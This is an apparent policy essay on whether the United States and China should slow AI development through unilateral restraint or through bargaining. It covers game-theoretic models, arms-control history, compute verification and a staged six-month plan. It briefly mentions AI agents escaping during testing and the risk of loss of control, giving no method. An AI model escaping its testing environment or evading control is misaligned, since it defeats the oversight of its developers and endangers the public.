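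None of these Chinese statements offers to slow development in China. They are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to American restraint, though, because the American government has shown very little. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some of their own work, but Washington has promised to stay ahead and has tightened its chip controls. Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated Amodei's personal essay as though it were White House policy. If Trump announced a pause, Beijing would be responding to a president who could change the controls, whereas Amodei is a company executive who wants to keep them.

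## Which AI measures suit restraint and which suit bargaining

A government could take some steps without asking for anything in return and keep others to trade, rather than combining restraint and pressure in one offer as Amodei's essay did. Which steps belong in each group depends on how AI differs from bombs and missiles, and on whether the United States and China would both prefer a slower race.

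### When both countries would rather go slowly

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model when cooperation becomes possible between two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The winner receives *A*, and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c* from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

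Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is the larger side, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80, or 24, and the payoffs are:

| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 40 |
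|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster, 26 for the slower | 44 for the faster, −4 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

When the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what its rival does. When the harm is 40, each would rather go slowly if the other does, but it has to be more than 60% sure (24 divided by 40) that the other will. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

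A first step of restraint can raise a rival's confidence above 60%, but it doesn't help if the harm is only 10. Leverage might help in that case. If a chip shortage meant that accelerating would raise China's chance of winning by 10 percentage points instead of 30, its gain would be 8, less than even the smaller harm. But chip controls may also lead Beijing to expect harsh treatment if it loses the race, which would lower *B* and make winning more valuable.

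Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so American caution achieves nothing once China is racing. They acknowledge that a different assumption would produce a different game. The worst known incidents of 2026 involved American companies' models, so slower American work would probably have reduced the danger whatever China did. Suppose each country that accelerates adds 30 points of harm. Accelerating then gains a country 24 points and loses it 30, whatever its rival does, so both go slowly even if neither trusts the other. A government that sees the danger this way has reason to adopt some safety measures for its own sake, much as Bush gave up nuclear artillery.

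The RAND researchers also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. With a harm of 10, accelerating is worth 14 more than going slowly in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in a given round, slow development needs to earn only about 0.7 more per round than fast development to make restraint worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, slow development needs to earn 14 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, unless governments come to see AGI as more dangerous. Once AGI arrives, there are no later rounds in which to punish a country that cheated.

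### How AI differs from missiles

In 1991 Bush could give up weapons he no longer wanted, but AI companies have few such things to give up. If they stop a training run, they lose growth that their investors are counting on. Bargaining therefore suits the larger measures better, because a company or government that gives up so much will usually want something in return. For the same reason, a country that does stop alone gives better evidence of its intentions than Kennedy did by postponing tests he did not need.

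An AI model is much harder to give up than a missile. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count missiles until none were left. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why no one can yet do this with a model. Developers save many copies on different machines during ordinary training. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a laptop. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival, and its researchers would still know how to build another.

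A dangerous model is a poor bargaining chip because governments cannot credibly trade away a model that already exists. They can bargain over the next training run or the computing hardware it would need. The closest Cold War parallel is the MIRV, which became very hard to ban once the United States had tested it.

Building the bargaining chip may also endanger the country that builds it. An MX missile in its silo did Americans little harm unless it helped to start a war, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. If the United States threatened to race unless China signed, carrying out the threat could also endanger Americans, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would do it. Or Beijing might believe the threat and race as well. These risks favour restraint in building models. If the United States wants leverage, a safer source would be something harmless to hold, such as control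 over the supply of computer chips.

Building models as leverage is also risky because the lead may end before the talks do. NATO waited eight years for the INF Treaty, while Amodei puts the American lead in models at a year or less. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over two years of talks, the requirement would fall to a ninth on the lowest estimate and to less than a three-thousandth on the highest. A treaty that set a fixed limit on training compute would soon permit the models it was meant to prevent. Restraint is faster because a government or company can start immediately. Bargaining is more practical over the supply of compute, where the American lead should last for years.

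Finally, Kennedy could stop nuclear tests himself, whereas private companies own the most advanced American models and have much of the expertise. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how a California law, SB 53, deals with this by having frontier companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. American companies can therefore begin restraint on their own, but they cannot offer Beijing any change in the chip controls. The president can change the controls, but would need the companies' agreement or new laws to slow training.

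### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

AI training is much harder to detect from outside than an atmospheric nuclear test. Satellite photos can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. To limit training, the two countries would probably have to let inspectors in.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why countries so often refuse arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough that a cheat would expect to be caught, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather use what it learns to attack or to build more weapons than keep the agreement.

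Suppose a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter China from cheating, but American satellites and spies provide only 40%. Inspections could raise the chance to 90%, but they would expose military secrets. If the inspections China can safely allow would raise it only to 50%, no agreement will be acceptable to both countries. If a new instrument raises it to 70% without exposing more secrets, an agreement becomes possible, even though neither country trusts the other more.

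The countries could have signed an agreement without inspections if satellites and spies had been enough. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They did not limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors might have been able to tell which a factory was making, but the British Admiralty feared they would also discover how low its stocks of war material were.

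Iraq's case was more extreme. The country had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Searching Saddam Hussein's palaces would have helped show that he had no such weapons, but it would also have revealed how his guards protected him at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

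In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own secret sites. It later got round this problem by proposing to inspect only one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength.

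Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This conclusion may understate the importance of domestic politics, but it suggests that rivals could gain more from an inspection method that exposes fewer secrets than from years of building trust.

Data centres, like interwar aircraft factories and unlike battleships, have both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty of controlling a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors looking for a banned training run might also learn a company's research methods, find ways to steal its model or discover what work it does for the military.

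### What inspectors could check now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as something governments could deploy today, but they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring of a data centre. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that governments and companies could introduce within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same methods could help monitor a later international agreement.

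Checking the work itself is much harder. In principle, a developer could prove mathematically that it had followed the rules. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that such a proof could take 500,000 times as much computing, and notes that existing methods do not hide the model's design.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device closer to the INF sensor. It would sit on the cable between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic for later checks, in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic.

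No device can monitor a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that reviewing the work done on declared chips would miss research at secret sites. Inspectors would have to look for those sites in satellite images and in records of electricity use and sales.

American, Chinese and other researchers are already working on these problems together. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, noting that the available methods vary in maturity. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and send inspectors to confirm it, but that better tools would let the centres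 resume serving customers.

A pause would therefore require far greater sacrifices now than it might in a few years. But waiting for better tools is also risky, because the models would improve in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States may not need China's cooperation if chip controls and very strong security preserve its lead. These measures would deal with Chinese competition, but not with the danger from American models.

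### Six measures compared

The table applies these considerations to six measures. The ratings are rough, and for the first five they assume that one country acts alone.

| Measure | Cost | Visibility to a rival | Reversibility | Tradability | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low, mainly embarrassment | Reports are visible, omissions are not | Reporting can stop, but disclosures are permanent | Low | Restraint |
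| Outside evaluators | Low to moderate, mainly time and secrecy | Their presence is visible, their findings only if published | Easy to end | Moderate, if both sides admit them | Restraint |
| Waiting periods before models are used in AI research | Low for two weeks, high for several months | Low without people inside the company | Very easy | Good for long waits | Restraint first, then bargaining |
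| Caps on research compute | Moderate to high | Very low without monitoring | Very easy | Good, with monitoring | Bargaining |
| A halt to large training runs | High | Low, unless the data centres shut down | Easy to resume, but a lost lead may not return | High | Bargaining |
| Chip exports | Low at first, since sales bring in money, but possibly high later | Sales are fairly visible, final users less so | Future sales can stop, but delivered chips cannot be recalled | High, if China wants the chips | Bargaining |

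Incident reporting is a good place to start because a warning can help the country that receives it without weakening the one that sends it. Washington would have little reason to withhold news of an escaped AI agent until Beijing offered something in return. The two governments have already agreed on a channel, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

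Outside evaluators could help verify an agreement as well as reassure the public. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy by seeing everything and reporting only whether a country had complied. METR's staff already have a similar role inside Anthropic. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an American organisation, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. An evaluator that both governments accepted would probably need staff from other countries.

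Waiting periods suit both restraint and bargaining because their length can be adjusted. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short enough for one side to try alone. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a much larger sacrifice, so a government might reasonably ask its rival to match it.

A cap on research compute may be the hardest measure to check. Parrack's version would let companies keep serving customers, which makes it cheaper than a full halt. But the same chips can serve customers or run research, and a company could switch them back to research without any visible change. A unilateral cap would therefore do little to reassure China, though it could still make American research safer.

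If Washington wanted to relax its chip controls, rented computing power would be a safer bargaining chip than exported hardware. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) explains that, under the rules of 16 November, data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Washington could offer some of these licences in a deal and withdraw them if China cheated. A Chinese company would then lose access to the chips, though it would keep any model it had already trained.

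### Six months of American first steps

The two approaches might work together. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI models, and the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. The president begins a series of steps based on Osgood's rules. American officials tell Beijing about the policy privately, then announce each step in advance and invite a reply of any kind.

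The American lead in compute would take the place of Osgood's nuclear deterrent. Washington would neither tighten nor relax its chip controls for six months. Beijing would still object, with some reason, because export controls hurt Chinese companies all the time, while a missile in its silo does no daily damage.

The president could start with the voluntary commitments companies have already made, but a compulsory waiting period would probably require Congress. Public opinion might help. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

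| Month | American step if China answers | Chinese answer | American step if China is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports serious AI incidents to Beijing | Reports an incident at a Chinese lab | The same |
| 2 | Publishes the location and power capacity of its large AI data centres | Lists its large civilian data centres | The same |
| 3 | Invites Chinese scientists to watch safety tests of an open-weight model | Holds a similar test for American scientists | The same |
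| 4 | Makes its labs wait 14 days before using new models in AI research | Delays its own labs' research by testing new models first | Publishes evaluators' findings on American models |
| 5 | Extends the wait to 30 days | Adopts a similar wait | Gives away the design of a monitoring device |
| 6 | Halts large training runs for a month and admits inspectors to one data centre | Does the same | Invites inspectors from a neutral country to one data centre |

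**If China reciprocates**, both countries slow down. Suppose American research runs at 90% of its normal speed in month 4, 80% in month 5 and 50% in month 6, because some research continues without large training runs. If Chinese research slows equally, the United States is still six months ahead at the end. Each country has also seen how the other handles inspectors at a single site, where the host country can choose what else they are likely to see.

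Washington could then begin to bargain, for example by licensing Chinese companies to rent computing power in monitored data centres in return for a longer halt with inspections at more sites. Until then, it would have given China no additional computing power.

If China does not respond, Osgood's third rule keeps the steps from becoming riskier. The United States does not slow its research, so it keeps its six-month lead. But these steps require too little sacrifice to prove much. Beijing might ignore them because it distrusts Washington, wants to race, or is waiting for a better offer on chips.

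Bidgood and Revill use the term "demonstrative verification" for when a country shows, without an inspection agreement, that it is keeping its word. The neutral inspections in month 6 would do this, and would give the United States useful practice even if Beijing ignored them. Washington could also adopt the 14-day wait in month 4 for its own safety. Slowing to 90% of normal speed for three months would shorten its lead by about nine days.

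The president should decide beforehand how long to wait for a rival to respond. After six months without a response, the United States could switch to a dual-track strategy and offer computing licences only in exchange for an inspected slowdown. If China showed no interest in that either, it would probably be because it preferred to race or did not want the licences.

**If China cheats in secret**, it does the most damage by pretending to cooperate, because that is when the United States slows down most. Suppose China gives all the answers in the table but continues research at full speed in a hidden data centre. It gains 0.1 months on the United States in month 4, 0.2 in month 5 and 0.5 in month 6, which reduces the American lead to 5.2 months. If the two governments extended the halt for another six months and nobody discovered the cheating, the lead would fall to 2.2 months.

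Keeping the chip controls would limit this loss. In the previous section's example, the leading Chinese lab had 26 units of compute. If China could hide only 10 units, the square-root rule suggests that its secret project would work at 62% of the lab's normal speed. The project would be too slow to help China in months 4 and 5, and would gain China only 0.12 months in each month of the halt. After seven months of halted training, the United States would still be about 5.2 months ahead. If it had already sold China enough chips to hide all 26 units, its lead would be 2.2 months.

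This protection would weaken as AI methods improved. On the lowest estimate of progress Barnett cites, a little over ten months of improvement would let a project with 10 units do what takes 26 units today. On the highest estimate, it would take less than three months. Any long halt would therefore also need limits on research into more efficient methods, which are even harder to check than limits on training.

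If American intelligence found a hidden data centre, the United States would, under Osgood's second rule, respond firmly and on a matching scale. It could resume training and refuse new computing licences but continue to exchange incident reports, which would be even more useful during a race. The evidence might well be ambiguous, as it was before the Moscow talks of 1963. If the hidden project were gaining 0.12 months on the United States each month, Washington could investigate for six months and lose about three weeks of its lead. At half a month each month, it would lose three months, or half its lead, over the same period.
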